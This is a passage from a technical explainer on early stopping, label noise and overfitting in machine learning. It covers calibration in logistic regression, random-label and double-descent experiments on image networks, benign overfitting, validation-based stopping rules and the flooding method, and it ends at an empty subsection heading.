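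excess error rate ≤ 2√(calibration error) ≤ √2 · √(excess log loss)

An excess log loss of 0.0002, for example, guarantees an error rate within 2 percentage points of the best possible. But a model with a very low error rate can still have a very high log loss.

Their simulation has 1,000 examples and 2,000 dimensions. The variance of the i-th direction is 1/i², and the true weights are 1 in the first 100 directions and 0 in the rest. Even the true weights misclassify about 29% of new examples, so the problem is noisy. It also suits early stopping, because the first ten directions account for 95% of the variance of the true score. During gradient descent, the excess log loss and excess error rate both become small, then grow again as the model begins to fit all the training labels.

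### Why the stopped model does well

Wu and colleagues prove that, for every problem of this kind, some stopping time makes the excess log loss shrink to zero as the number of examples n grows. By the inequality above, the calibration error and the excess error rate then shrink to zero too. This holds in any number of dimensions, even infinitely many.

The proof compares the model on the gradient descent path with a fixed set of weights u. For small enough steps of size η, the weights w after t steps satisfy

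‖w − u‖²/(2ηt) + training loss of w ≤ training loss of u + ‖u‖²/(2ηt)

where ‖·‖ is the length of a set of weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. As long as the training loss of w is no lower than that of u, the distance from w to u can't exceed the length of u, so w is at most twice as long as u. Training therefore reaches the training loss of u before the weights have become very large.

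For weights up to a given length, the gap between training and test loss is at most on the order of that length divided by √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. So if training stops as soon as the model's training loss matches that of u, its test loss can't be much higher than u's.

Wu and colleagues construct u by keeping the true weights in the k directions that contribute most to the score and setting the others to zero. They interpret k as the number of dimensions in which the stopped model can learn the truth, while it ignores the rest. A larger k leaves out less of the true score but makes u longer, which loosens the bound. If k grows slowly with n, both sources of error go to zero. If w* has finite length, a later stopping time gives a bound that shrinks faster as n grows. With variances of 1/i², as in the simulation, this bound on the excess log loss falls roughly as n^(−2/3), whereas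 the general bound never falls faster than n^(−1/2).

### Why full training ruins the probabilities

If training never stops, the log loss on new examples grows without limit, and the calibration error stays above a positive constant. This happens because many inputs have a true probability well away from 0 and 1 and do not lie on the model's final boundary. As the weights grow, the scores of these inputs grow in proportion, and their predicted probabilities go to 0 or 1. But both labels still occur for these inputs, and when the label with the lower predicted probability occurs, the loss is roughly the size of the score.

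This argument applies whatever the direction of the weights, so even weights pointing exactly along w* would have an infinite log loss in the limit. The log loss grows slowly, though. In *Benefits of Early Stopping*, a set of slides on the paper, Wu gives the length of the weights as order ln t, so the log loss rises by similar amounts each time training becomes ten times longer, as in the last rows of the table.

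### Why memorising can also hurt accuracy

If the weights were only the wrong size, rescaling them would fix the problem. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared error rates, which don't depend on the weights' size. They found a class of problems in which every model that fits all the training labels does badly, however it was trained. In this class, the true score depends on only a few directions, the noise level is constant, and the number of dimensions is about n ln n. The excess error rate of models that fit every label shrinks only logarithmically as n grows, so they need exponentially many examples to reach a given excess error. Under weak conditions, gradient descent with early stopping needs only polynomially many.

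If the excess error falls as 1/√n, making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many examples, so someone who starts with 1,000 needs 100,000. If it falls as 1/ln n, they need 10³⁰. Both rates apply across a series of increasingly large problems, because the number of dimensions grows with n.

The cause is the amount of weight a linear model needs to memorise noisy labels. A model that used only the few informative directions would be clearly wrong on a constant fraction of the n training examples. To fit those examples, it has to put weight on the uninformative directions. In d dimensions, weights of length 1 on those directions can give each of these examples a margin of at most about √(d/n). With d near n ln n, this is only about √(ln n), so roughly a 1/ln n share of the squared weights has to go to the uninformative directions. On new examples, these weights add random amounts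 to the score and turn some right answers into wrong ones.

The same reasoning suggests that memorising the exceptions takes a smaller share of the weights as d grows. With vastly more dimensions than examples, that share is tiny, so this argument no longer rules out good accuracy. The serial-number model is an extreme case, and several papers, including one by Cao, Gu and Belkin, prove favourable error bounds for maximum-margin classifiers under other assumptions. Deep networks can also fit wrong labels with little harm to accuracy. Wu and colleagues say their results don't contradict this work, since a fully trained model can be accurate and still be badly calibrated or need more data than one stopped early. They conjecture that when the variances fall quickly, the maximum-margin model's excess error doesn't shrink at all.

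### A penalty instead of a stopping time

Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared weights to the training loss. With any positive penalty, enlarging the weights eventually increases the penalty more than it reduces the loss, so the total has a minimum at finite weights, which the loss alone lacks. The bounds for the stopped model also apply to this solution, with small changes.

The stopped and penalised solutions also stay fairly close to each other. Wu and colleagues match a stopping time t with a penalty λ = 1/t, counting time as before, and use the penalised solution as u in the inequality above. This shows that the distance between the two weight vectors is at most 71% of the length of the stopped one. The angle between them is therefore at most 45 degrees and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, as mentioned earlier. These limits hold at every stopping time but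 are much looser than the match for squared error.

On separable data, the angle between the two solutions shrinks to zero late in training because both turn towards the maximum-margin direction. With a suitable choice of penalty, the distance between them also goes to zero if the examples nearest the boundary span all the directions in which the data vary, which is common in high dimensions. Otherwise the distance can grow without limit, as Wu and colleagues show with a dataset of two examples.

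### Stopping rules that need the answer

The main limit of these results is that they show a good stopping time exists but don't give a usable way to find it. Their rule stops training when the training loss falls to that of the true weights, or of their k most important parts, but the true weights are what training is supposed to find. In the serial-number example, the true weights have a training loss of 0.50. The rule would stop at about t = 12, when the model's stated probability is 77% and its test loss is 0.502, very close to the best possible. But setting the threshold at 0.50 requires knowing that a fifth of the labels are exceptions.

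These guarantees also assume that the true probabilities have exactly the logistic form. If they don't, the guarantee for the stopped model's log loss relative to the best linear weights still holds for suitably well-behaved inputs, but the guarantees for calibration and accuracy may fail.

In *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (August 2026), Buna, Liu and Rebeschini dropped this assumption for one important case. Their examples come from two bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, one for each label, with a fixed share of the labels flipped at random. The flips break the logistic form because no input has a certain label, however typical it is of its cloud. In simulations with 972 examples, 3,888 dimensions and 10% of labels flipped, the excess error rate first fell and then rose as the model approached a perfect fit.

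Buna and colleagues prove that when the variances of the directions fall quickly, stopped gradient descent is as good as any method can be in the worst case, up to a constant factor. Its excess error falls as n^(−2/3) when the variances are 1/i², and as (ln n)/n when they fall exponentially. These rates depend on a sharper bound, which makes the excess error at most proportional to the excess log loss instead of to its square root. They also prove that the excess error of models that fit every label can't fall faster than about n/d when d is much larger than n. With d near n ln n, this bound is again 1/ln n. The proof doesn't require the true score to depend on only a few directions.

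Their stopping rule can't be computed from the data either. It ends training when the weights become four times as long as those of the best possible classifier. By then the training loss is at least as low as that of the best logistic weights, and the weights are still short enough for the training loss to be a fair guide to the loss on new data. Buna and colleagues call the stopping time an existence result. They add that existing rules that use only the data are best understood for regression, where training and testing use the same loss. Here, training lowers the log loss, but the goal is a low error rate.

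### Accuracy or probabilities

Whether to stop early therefore depends partly on how people will use the model. If they need only the more likely label, the size of the weights doesn't matter, and Soudry and colleagues' advice to continue despite a rising validation loss can be sound. Following this advice is safest when the labels have little noise, because the maximum-margin direction is then usually good. When many labels are random and the dimensions only modestly outnumber the examples, full training can also worsen the direction of the weights, and rescaling them afterwards won't correct it.

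If people act on the model's probabilities, full training is harmful even where it doesn't change the error rate. Suppose a bank automatically approves any payment to which a model assigns at least a 95% probability of being genuine. With the serial-number model at t = 100, the bank would approve no payments automatically, because the model never assigns a probability above 80%. At t = 10,000,000, the bank would approve every payment that the model labels as genuine, and one in five of them would be fraudulent.

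## Image classifiers trained on partly wrong labels

The models in the last two sections multiplied each input by a single weight. Deep neural networks, the usual choice for classifying images, pass an image through many layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear step after each, so later layers work on features that earlier layers have learned. No short formula describes how training changes such a network, so researchers rely mostly on experiments in which they randomise some of the training labels. They know which labels are random, so they can measure how the test error changes as the network fits them.

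### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. A network with 1.65 million parameters still fitted every label, but its accuracy on test photographs was 9.8%, which is chance. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, the network also fitted every label, and its test accuracy was 86%. Fitting the random labels took only a few times as long as fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95% of random labels.

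The result undermined the common view that trained networks do well on new images because they are too limited to fit accidental patterns. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, a network that limited would have failed on the random labels, and its training error would have stayed high. But the training error was zero in both cases, so it did not show whether the network had learned anything. This is the deep-learning version of the polynomial that passes through any set of points. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a network with two layers and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d inputs each. For their version of CIFAR-10, that is about 102,000 weights.

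Regularisation did not explain the difference either. Removing weight decay and random cropping (which shows the network a slightly different part of each photograph each time) lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 89% to 86%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that regularisation can help but is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small generalisation gap.

"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" reports mixed evidence on early stopping when training with the true labels. Early stopping gave no benefit on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, test accuracy peaked at 63.2% and ended at 59.8% without any regularisation, and fell from a peak of 72.6% to 67.2% with weight decay alone. The paper calls the gains from stopping at the peak "potential" because the test images themselves were used to find it. But with 50,000 test images, lucky selection can account for only a small part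 of differences this large.

### Patterns before noise

A network that can memorise its whole training set may still learn patterns that generalise first. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 after randomising between 20% and 80% of the labels. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy was high, then fell as the networks fitted the random labels.

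They also measured how complicated the networks' decisions were, using the share of validation images that a tiny change to the pixels would move into another class. This share was much larger for networks fitted to random labels than for those fitted to real ones. In another experiment, they trained 100 networks for one epoch, or pass through the training set. With real data, all or nearly all of the networks classified many of the same examples correctly. With random pixels as inputs, examples differed in difficulty no more than expected by chance.

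The order makes sense in terms of gradients. Thousands of correctly labelled cat images push the same weights in the same direction, whereas few other examples push the weights the same way as a randomly labelled image. The serial-number model in the last section also learned its one informative feature long before it had memorised the exceptions. If the useful part of training comes first and the harmful part later, the natural remedy is to stop in between. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová describe this separation in time as the motivation for using early stopping against wrong labels.

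Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, made it harder for networks to fit random labels, with little loss of accuracy on real ones.

However, when they replaced some of the handwritten digits with random pixels, the best validation accuracy required a larger network than it did on clean data. They hypothesised that extra capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the real examples. They saw no such relationship with random labels on CIFAR-10.

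### Double descent by model size

Fitting linear models with different numbers of random features to ten data points, each with one input and one answer, shows how extra capacity could help. A model with 4 parameters can't pass through all ten points, so its best fit is a smooth curve near them. A model with 10 parameters can pass through all of them in only one way, which involves wild swings between the points. A model with 10,000 parameters can pass through them in infinitely many ways, and gradient descent from zero finds a smooth one. The 10-parameter model makes the worst predictions on new inputs.

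In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found the same pattern in deep networks. They trained versions of a standard 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs each, varying the width and giving up to 20% of the examples a wrong label. As the width increased, the test error fell, rose to a peak, and fell again. The peak came at about the width where the networks could just fit the whole training set.

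Nakkiran and colleagues predict where the peak will be from the effective model complexity of a training procedure, which they define as the largest number of examples on which it reaches a training error of about zero. They expect the peak when this number is close to n, the number of examples actually used. When it is well below or well above n, they expect any increase in complexity to reduce the test error. They call this a hypothesis, and they don't specify how close to n the complexity must be for the peak to occur.

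Anything that makes the training set harder to fit should then move the peak towards larger models. Adding label noise, cropping images at random and adding examples all did this. More data could therefore do harm. For some sizes of a translation model, training on 18,000 samples gave a worse test loss than training on 4,000, because the larger set was close to the limit of what those models could fit.

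Label noise raises the peak in test error, but the peak can occur without it. With no added noise, test error levelled off around the critical size on CIFAR-10 but peaked on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Nakkiran and colleagues think the cause is a mismatch between the model and the data, which wrong labels make worse.

### Double descent by training time

Longer training also raises a network's effective complexity, because it lets the network fit more examples. A large network therefore passes through the dangerous range during training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that, with 20% label noise, test error fell throughout training in small networks, which never came close to fitting the training set. In medium-sized networks, which could barely fit it, the error fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. In large networks the error fell, rose and fell again, and with 10% label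 noise it could end lower than its first minimum. Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that early stopping helps only in a relatively narrow range of model sizes.

This conclusion depends on the amount of noise. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) varied the share of random labels in CIFAR-10 from 0 to 10% and found no second descent at any width when the share was below 2.5%. The paper also describes conditions under which a second descent occurs but stopping at the first minimum loses nothing. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) again found a second descent with 20% noisy labels, but only in networks above a certain width.

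*Early Stopping in Deep Networks* explains the second descent differently. Different parts of a network learn at different speeds, so each has its own trade-off between bias and variance, and the test error is their sum. Two U-shaped curves with minima at different times can add up to a curve with a hump. If this is right, adjusting the step size for each part should line up the minima. The paper reports that doing so removes the hump and significantly improves the result of early stopping. A second descent would then be a sign that the learning speeds are badly matched, and not a reason to train for longer.

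Another point in favour of early stopping is that Nakkiran and colleagues often found no double descent by model size when they stopped training each network at its lowest test error, though they found one exception, on CIFAR-100 without label noise. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that standard regularisation of this kind may be why double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language and image models improve with size. But a method that removes the peak in test error at intermediate sizes isn't necessarily better than full training for much larger models.

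### Where the noise goes

We can use linear regression to calculate why models far beyond the peak can do well. The earlier two-direction example had 100 training examples, a noise variance of 10, and one strong direction with variance 1 and a true coefficient of 1. Here we replace its single weak direction with many, which all have true coefficients of zero and equally share a total variance of 10. Gradient descent starts with all weights at zero and runs until it converges. When many sets of weights fit the data exactly, it reaches the one with the smallest squared length. As Zhang and colleagues explain, this is because each step only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, and only one combination of those inputs fits every label.

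The results below assume bell-shaped inputs and are averages over samples. An untrained model has an excess test loss of 1.

| Weak directions | Training loss | Excess test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 4.9 | 10.6 |
| 90 | 0.9 | 114 |
| 110 | 0 | 100 |
| 200 | 0 | 10.1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.093 |

The model with a million useless directions fits all the noise and still predicts slightly better than the model with none. Each training example has its own pattern across the weak directions, and when there are far more directions than examples, these patterns hardly overlap. The model can then correct its prediction for one training example with little effect on the others. A new example has a different pattern, so the corrections nearly cancel out on it. What remains adds about nσ²/p to the test loss, where p is the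 number of weak directions. In the last row, this is 0.001.

The weak directions also fit a small part of the signal. In the last row, the strong coefficient ends at about 91% of its fully fitted value, as it would under ridge regression with λ = 0.1, the ideal penalty for this direction. In general, the built-in penalty equals the total variance of the weak directions divided by n. The weak directions therefore regularise the direction that matters, even though the training loss is zero.

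Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens. Up to constant factors, the noise adds

σ² · (k/n + n/R)

to the excess test loss, where k is the number of strong directions and R is the effective number of weak ones. R equals the square of the sum of the weak variances divided by the sum of their squares, so it is simply the number of weak directions if all their variances are equal. For 10,000 weak directions in the example, the formula gives 0.2, close to the 0.19 in the table. Overfitting is benign, meaning that a perfect fit comes close to the best possible predictions, when k is much smaller than n and R is much larger. The total variance must also be small compared with n, or the weak directions absorb too much of the signal.

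These conditions are hard to meet. If the variances form a fixed infinite sequence, they must fall only slightly faster than 1/i, but fast enough that their sum is finite. With variances of 1/i², as in the logistic regression simulation above, there would effectively be too few weak directions, and the harm would not disappear with more data. Benign overfitting occurs much more easily when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples.

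Deep networks may meet similar conditions, but nobody has derived this from the theorem. Very wide networks behave almost like linear models with a huge number of features, whose variances can fall slowly. Bartlett and colleagues say that their result doesn't apply directly even to these networks, because the proof requires features built from independent components, which theirs are not. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* reports an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. The second descent disappeared when the images kept only their 100 strongest principal components or fewer, which also suggests that low-variance directions matter.

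*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) attributes the advantage of larger models to their simplicity. Beyond the peak, larger models reach a similar training loss but can be more compressible, meaning that a shorter description can reproduce them. On this account, adding parameters increases the number of simple solutions that training can find, and so can work as a kind of regularisation.

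### Cats, dogs and cars

A benign result shows that full training does well, but not that it does better than stopping early. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová compared the two directly. Their training set had 2,800 cat and 2,800 dog images from CIFAR-10 with correct labels, and 1,400 car images, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. They tracked the test error on 2,000 new cat and dog images, and also the memorisation error, which is the share of training cars whose random label the network did not reproduce.

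The networks had about 1, 10 or 100 parameters per training example. The shallowest had two layers, and the deepest was a 28-layer residual network, in which shortcuts carry a layer's input past the next few layers. In one further model, the image features stayed at their random starting values and only the final layer learned. The other networks trained for 1,500 epochs without weight decay or altered images. Most of the curves average about 30 runs from different starting points.

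In the small or shallow networks and in the model with fixed features, test error fell at first and then rose as the memorisation error approached zero. Large deep networks showed almost no such rise. Their test error was lowest after they had fitted every random label, so stopping earlier gave no visible benefit.

The random labels were all on cars, so a network might limit the damage by treating cars separately. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with random labels on some of the cats and dogs instead. At the two larger sizes, the deeper networks again did best after memorising every random label. Some of them then got visibly worse, though less so than the two-layer network.

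They also tested training methods closer to normal practice. They trained five kinds of network, each with about 2.7 million parameters, using cross-entropy, randomly cropped and mirrored images, and a step size that shrank over time. All five fitted all the random labels, and their test error then stayed nearly constant for the rest of training, up to 2,000 epochs. For one residual network, they varied the training set from 1,536 to 9,216 images and the share of random labels up to 80%. The final accuracy differed greatly between these conditions, but it did not drop substantially late in training in any of them.

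The evidence covers only the choice between two labels on a few thousand small photographs, and it concerns error rates, not predicted probabilities. Under cross-entropy, the training loss kept falling after the networks had fitted the last random label. The networks were therefore becoming more confident, which can ruin calibration, as the section on logistic regression showed. *Pre-interpolation Loss Behaviour in Neural Networks* (Venter, Theunissen and Davel, 2021) traced test losses that rose while accuracy stayed steady to extreme losses on a small minority of images.

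Interpolation in the strict sense requires more than fitting every random label. In the experiments with squared loss, a car counted as memorised once its score had the same sign as its label, but a training loss of zero would require the score to equal the label exactly. After 1,500 epochs, the training loss was still positive and falling slowly. The experiments therefore show that fitting the random labels does little harm in these networks, but training stopped before the loss reached its minimum.

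### A model in which interpolation is best

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analysed an exactly solvable problem to find out whether full training can be strictly better than stopping at any earlier point. The inputs are random points in many dimensions. A share 1 − ε of the labels follows a linear rule, +1 on one side of a boundary and −1 on the other, and the remaining share ε is random. The learner is kernel regression, which is linear regression on many computed features.

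A kernel assigns a similarity to each pair of examples. When the number of examples and the number of dimensions are both large, the table of similarities between training examples is approximately

K = μ₁² · C + μ⋆² · I

plus a term that doesn't affect the errors. Here C contains the ordinary linear similarities between inputs, and the model uses them to learn the rule. I is the identity matrix, which makes each example similar only to itself. It works like the serial numbers in the last section, since it lets the model memorise a label without affecting new examples. Write b for the ratio μ⋆²/μ₁², the strength of this private part relative to the shared part.

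After full training, the model reproduces every training label exactly. But its predictions for new inputs keep only a fraction s/(s + b) of the fit along a direction with sample variance s, which is the ridge fraction with b as the penalty. The private part of the kernel therefore acts as a built-in ridge penalty, like the million weak directions above. The best value of b is

b = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

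which is 0.94 when 10% of the labels are random and 1.45 when 20% are. This is the ratio of noise to signal when a linear model predicts the labels, the same quantity that set the ideal ridge penalty for linear regression.

Three regimes follow from this:

- If b is below the best value, the built-in penalty is too weak. The test error falls and then rises, so stopping early helps.
- If b is above it, the penalty is too strong. The test error falls until the end of training, but the final model is worse than one with a better kernel.
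- If b equals the best value, the test error also falls until the end, and no other kernel of this type does as well at any stopping time.

The linear example behaves similarly. When a million weak directions share a total variance of 10, full training ends with the strong coefficient almost at its best value, so stopping early would gain almost nothing. With a total variance of 1, the coefficient passes its best value and the excess test loss ends at about 0.10. With a total variance of 100, the coefficient gets only halfway to its best value and the excess test loss ends at about 0.28, even though training was still improving the model.

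Whether stopping early reduces test error depends only on the share of random labels. The number of examples per dimension affects only the size of the gain. For a kernel with b = 1.89, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová calculated that stopping early gains nothing with up to 26% random labels. Above that, the contours on their map of the gain run from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points of test error. Continuing to interpolation therefore raises test error only slightly with that kernel, but in one of their simulations with other settings, test error rose substantially late in training.

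When the built-in penalty is too weak, an explicit ridge penalty can make up the exact shortfall and reach the best possible test error, whereas early stopping only comes close. This agrees with the linear regression results, where ridge was ideal for signals spread evenly over the directions. The kernel analysis similarly assumes that the rule has no special alignment with the strong directions of the data. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová note that such an alignment, which favoured early stopping in linear regression, could move the boundary.

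Another experiment used a standard kernel on real photographs of cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars. Depending on one setting of the kernel, the test error either rose late in training or stayed almost level. As the second regime would suggest, the settings with little to gain from early stopping were not necessarily the most accurate.

### What the theory does not explain about deep networks

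The kernel model shows that wrong labels don't by themselves make early stopping necessary. But a kernel's features are fixed, whereas a deep network learns its features during training. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová don't claim that large deep networks end up with anything close to the best kernel, and they leave open how training could produce it.

Existing theories of networks that do learn their features instead support early stopping. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová cite two from 2025, *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, by Montanari and Urbani, and *On the role of label noise in the feature learning process*, by Han and colleagues. Both analyse shallow networks and find that, under the conditions they cover, fitting the noisy labels eventually makes predictions worse. This matches the experiments on shallow networks but doesn't explain the results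 for deep ones.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová compared shallow and deep networks with similar numbers of parameters per example, so the number of parameters can't be the whole explanation. Depth may matter because it changes which features a network learns, but they varied whole architectures, so their experiments did not isolate a cause.

Experiments on deep networks also gave conflicting results. With 20% wrong labels, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the test error of large residual networks rose in the middle of training before falling again, while the large residual networks trained on cats, dogs and cars showed hardly any rise. Nakkiran and colleagues used ten classes instead of two, wrong labels in every class, and about seven times as many images. Any of these differences could make the wrong labels harder to fit without worsening predictions on other images, and neither paper tests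 which one matters.

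## Deciding when to stop: validation sets and loss floors

The experiments in the last section tracked test error over whole training runs, so the best stopping time was visible afterwards. An engineer training a new network has to decide during the run. The training loss is a poor guide because it keeps falling whether or not further training reduces test error. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová note that choosing a stopping time in practice requires validation data.

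### Patience

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Keep part of the labelled data out of training as a validation set.
2. Measure the loss on this set at regular intervals, such as after every epoch, and save the weights whenever the loss is the lowest so far. Each saved copy is a checkpoint.
3. Stop when a set number of checks in a row, known as the patience, have brought no new lowest value.
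4. Use the last saved checkpoint instead of the weights at the end of the run.

Suppose successive checks give validation losses of 0.70, 0.52, 0.48, 0.50, 0.47, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.48. With a patience of three, training ends after the eighth check and the engineer keeps the fifth checkpoint. Training would end after the fourth check with a patience of one, and the engineer would keep the slightly worse third checkpoint.

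Patience matters because real validation curves have many local minima. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* shows a curve with 16 of them before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400, with the lowest at epoch 205. Training to epoch 400 took about seven times as long as stopping shortly after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, and improved the best validation error by only 1.1%.

In the 1990s, Prechelt compared 14 stopping rules in 1,296 training runs on 12 problems. The rules were of three kinds, and all kept the best checkpoint. GL rules stop training when the validation error is a certain percentage above its lowest value so far. UP rules stop it when the validation error has risen at several checks in a row, with one check every five epochs. PQ rules divide the GL percentage by a measure of how fast the training error is falling, so they allow a higher validation error while training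 is progressing quickly. The table gives training time and test error relative to the GL rule with a 2% threshold.

| Rule | Training time | Test error | Runs in which it found the lowest validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP, 2 rises | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| GL, 2% | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| UP, 4 rises | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
| PQ, ratio of 3 | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |
| UP, 8 rises | 3.26 | 0.988 | 76% |

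The last column counts the runs in which a rule matched the lowest validation error that any of the 14 rules found. Training takes about four times as long with the slowest rules as with the quickest, and the test error is about 4% lower. Prechelt therefore advises using a quick rule unless such a small improvement is worth the extra computing time. GL rules suit someone who trains several networks and keeps the best, because they often find the lowest validation error. UP rules give a better average result from a single run. The networks had at most 32 units in a layer and the datasets at most 7,200 examples, so the exact trade-off may differ for modern networks.

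### What to monitor

The result also depends on which score the engineer monitors. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and a 50-layer residual network on two photograph datasets. They ran every network for the full number of epochs, then worked out where a patience of 20 epochs would have stopped it. For each run, they calculated how far the chosen checkpoint's test score fell below the best test score at any epoch. For networks trained with cross-entropy, the table shows the shortfall in accuracy that one run in twenty exceeded.

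| Data | Score monitored on the validation set | Best checkpoint of the full run | Patience of 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | Cross-entropy | 12.5% | 17.1% |
| Tables | Accuracy | 10.4% | 19.8% |
| Photographs | Cross-entropy | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Photographs | Accuracy | 1.8% | 3.0% |

On photographs, the choice of score mattered far more than stopping early. As in the last section, a few confident mistakes can raise cross-entropy, so stopping at its lowest point can be too early if the goal is accuracy.

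On tabular data, accuracy was the better score for choosing among all the checkpoints but the worse one for deciding when to stop. It probably did worse at stopping because it changes in jumps. The smallest datasets left about 135 examples for validation, so one example changed the accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Twenty epochs can easily pass without a new high while the network is still learning, and the stopping rule does not count a tie as an improvement.

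The worst failure came when Apicella and colleagues trained on photographs with a different loss and monitored macro-F1, a score that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. The shortfall was 3.7% when they chose from the full run but 97.2% with the patience rule, which ended some runs before the network had learned much.

They tried only a patience of 20 epochs, which is very short for the tabular networks, since these trained for up to 20,000. They also compared each rule with the best test score of the whole run. That score is partly luck, because the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate performance (the optimiser's curse), so even an ideal rule would show some shortfall. The comparison between rules is more informative than the absolute figures. It suggests using a smooth loss to decide when to stop and the target score to choose the checkpoint, a combination they leave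 for future work.

Validation examples also can't be used for training. Amari, Murata and colleagues (1995) calculated that even perfectly timed early stopping gains little when data are plentiful. They found that it does help with smaller samples, but that is also when holding out examples does the most harm. Prechelt suggests finding a good stopping time and then training again from scratch on all the data. But the best epoch depends partly on the random starting weights and the order of the examples, so it may not suit the second run.

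### Flooding: a floor under the training loss

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, raised this objection to early stopping and proposed controlling the training loss directly. In their method, called flooding, the user picks a floor b, and the program minimises

|L − b| + b

instead of the training loss L. If b is 0.10, a training loss of 0.30 still counts as 0.30, but 0.07 counts as 0.13 and 0 counts as 0.20. Below the floor the slope has the opposite sign, so gradient descent raises the training loss until it is above the floor again.

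In a model with a single weight w, a training loss of w², a loss floor of 0.04 and a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies w by 0.8 when the loss is above the floor and by 1.2 when it is below. When w has fallen to 0.210, the loss is 0.044. The next five steps take the loss to 0.028, 0.041, 0.026, 0.037 and 0.054, and it keeps moving around the floor for as long as training runs.

A step down followed by a step up does not quite return to the starting point. In the example, the pair multiplies w by 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. In general, for small steps of size η, it changes the parameters by approximately

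−(η²/2) · ∇‖∇L‖²

which is a small step towards places where the loss is less steep. Holland and Nakatani, in *Soft ascent-descent as a stable and flexible alternative to flooding*, describe this link. Ishida and colleagues had hoped that the network would drift into a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, and they did measure a flatter test loss after flooding. Networks in flat regions often generalise well, although flatness isn't necessary for it.

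Flooding is a literal form of satisficing in machine learning, because the user decides in advance what training loss is good enough. But a satisficer in Simon's sense would accept any loss at or below that threshold, whereas flooding pushes a lower loss back up.

Ishida and colleagues first tested the loss floor on artificial data with 100 training and 100 validation examples. In one dataset, a wavy line in the plane separated the two labels, and the researchers flipped 1%, 5% or 10% of the labels at random. They trained networks with 51 floors from 0 to 0.50 and kept the floor with the best validation accuracy. They averaged the results over ten trials.

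| Labels flipped | Accuracy, trained to the end | Accuracy, best checkpoint | Accuracy, flooding to the end | Average floor chosen | Lowest possible log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.6% | 94.5% | 94.7% | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 87.9% | 90.6% | 90.2% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 78.5% | 83.9% | 85.8% | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The last column is the log loss of someone who knows the line and the flipping rate. A training loss below this level is a sign that the network has fitted some of the flipped labels. The chosen floors rise with this level but stay below it. This is similar to the discrepancy principle for linear regression, which stops training at the noise level. Flooding clearly beats training to the end when many labels are wrong, but keeping the best checkpoint achieves most of that gain.

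Flooding helped less on five standard image datasets with their original labels. The largest gain on CIFAR-10 was from 88.1% to 89.6%, when training also used altered images and a shrinking step size. Without those two techniques, flooding made no real difference (75.3% compared with 75.4%). On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 63.7%, less than the chance variation in a test on 10,000 images. The networks often still classified every training image correctly at the chosen floor. A floor of 0.05 corresponds to an average probability of about 95% for the right label (as a geometric mean), so flooding mostly limited the networks' confidence.

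*AdaFlood* (Bae, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison, using early stopping in every run. On CIFAR-10, plain flooding reached 87.6% and ordinary training 87.8%. On CIFAR-100, flooding was slightly worse, at 55.9% compared with 56.6%.

### Why a floor might help

Ishida and colleagues support flooding with one theorem. If the floor is no higher than a model's test loss, the flooded training loss estimates the test loss at least as accurately as the ordinary training loss, measured by mean squared error. For example, if the test loss is 0.30, the training loss 0.04 and the floor 0.10, the flooded loss is 0.16, which is closer to 0.30. But the theorem applies to a model fixed in advance, so it doesn't show that training on the flooded loss finds a better model.

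The level of the training loss can't fully explain any benefit of a loss floor. *No Free Lunch for Early Stopping* (1999) shows that if all models with the same training error are equally likely to be picked, aiming for a fixed training error above the minimum increases the expected error on new examples. The same logic applies to the pool of a thousand classifiers, where one with 66 right answers out of 100 is more likely to be the good one than one with 60. A floor can therefore help only if training tends to reach models that are better than average for that loss, either because of the path it takes from the starting point or because it later drifts towards flatter regions.

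### Floors for single examples

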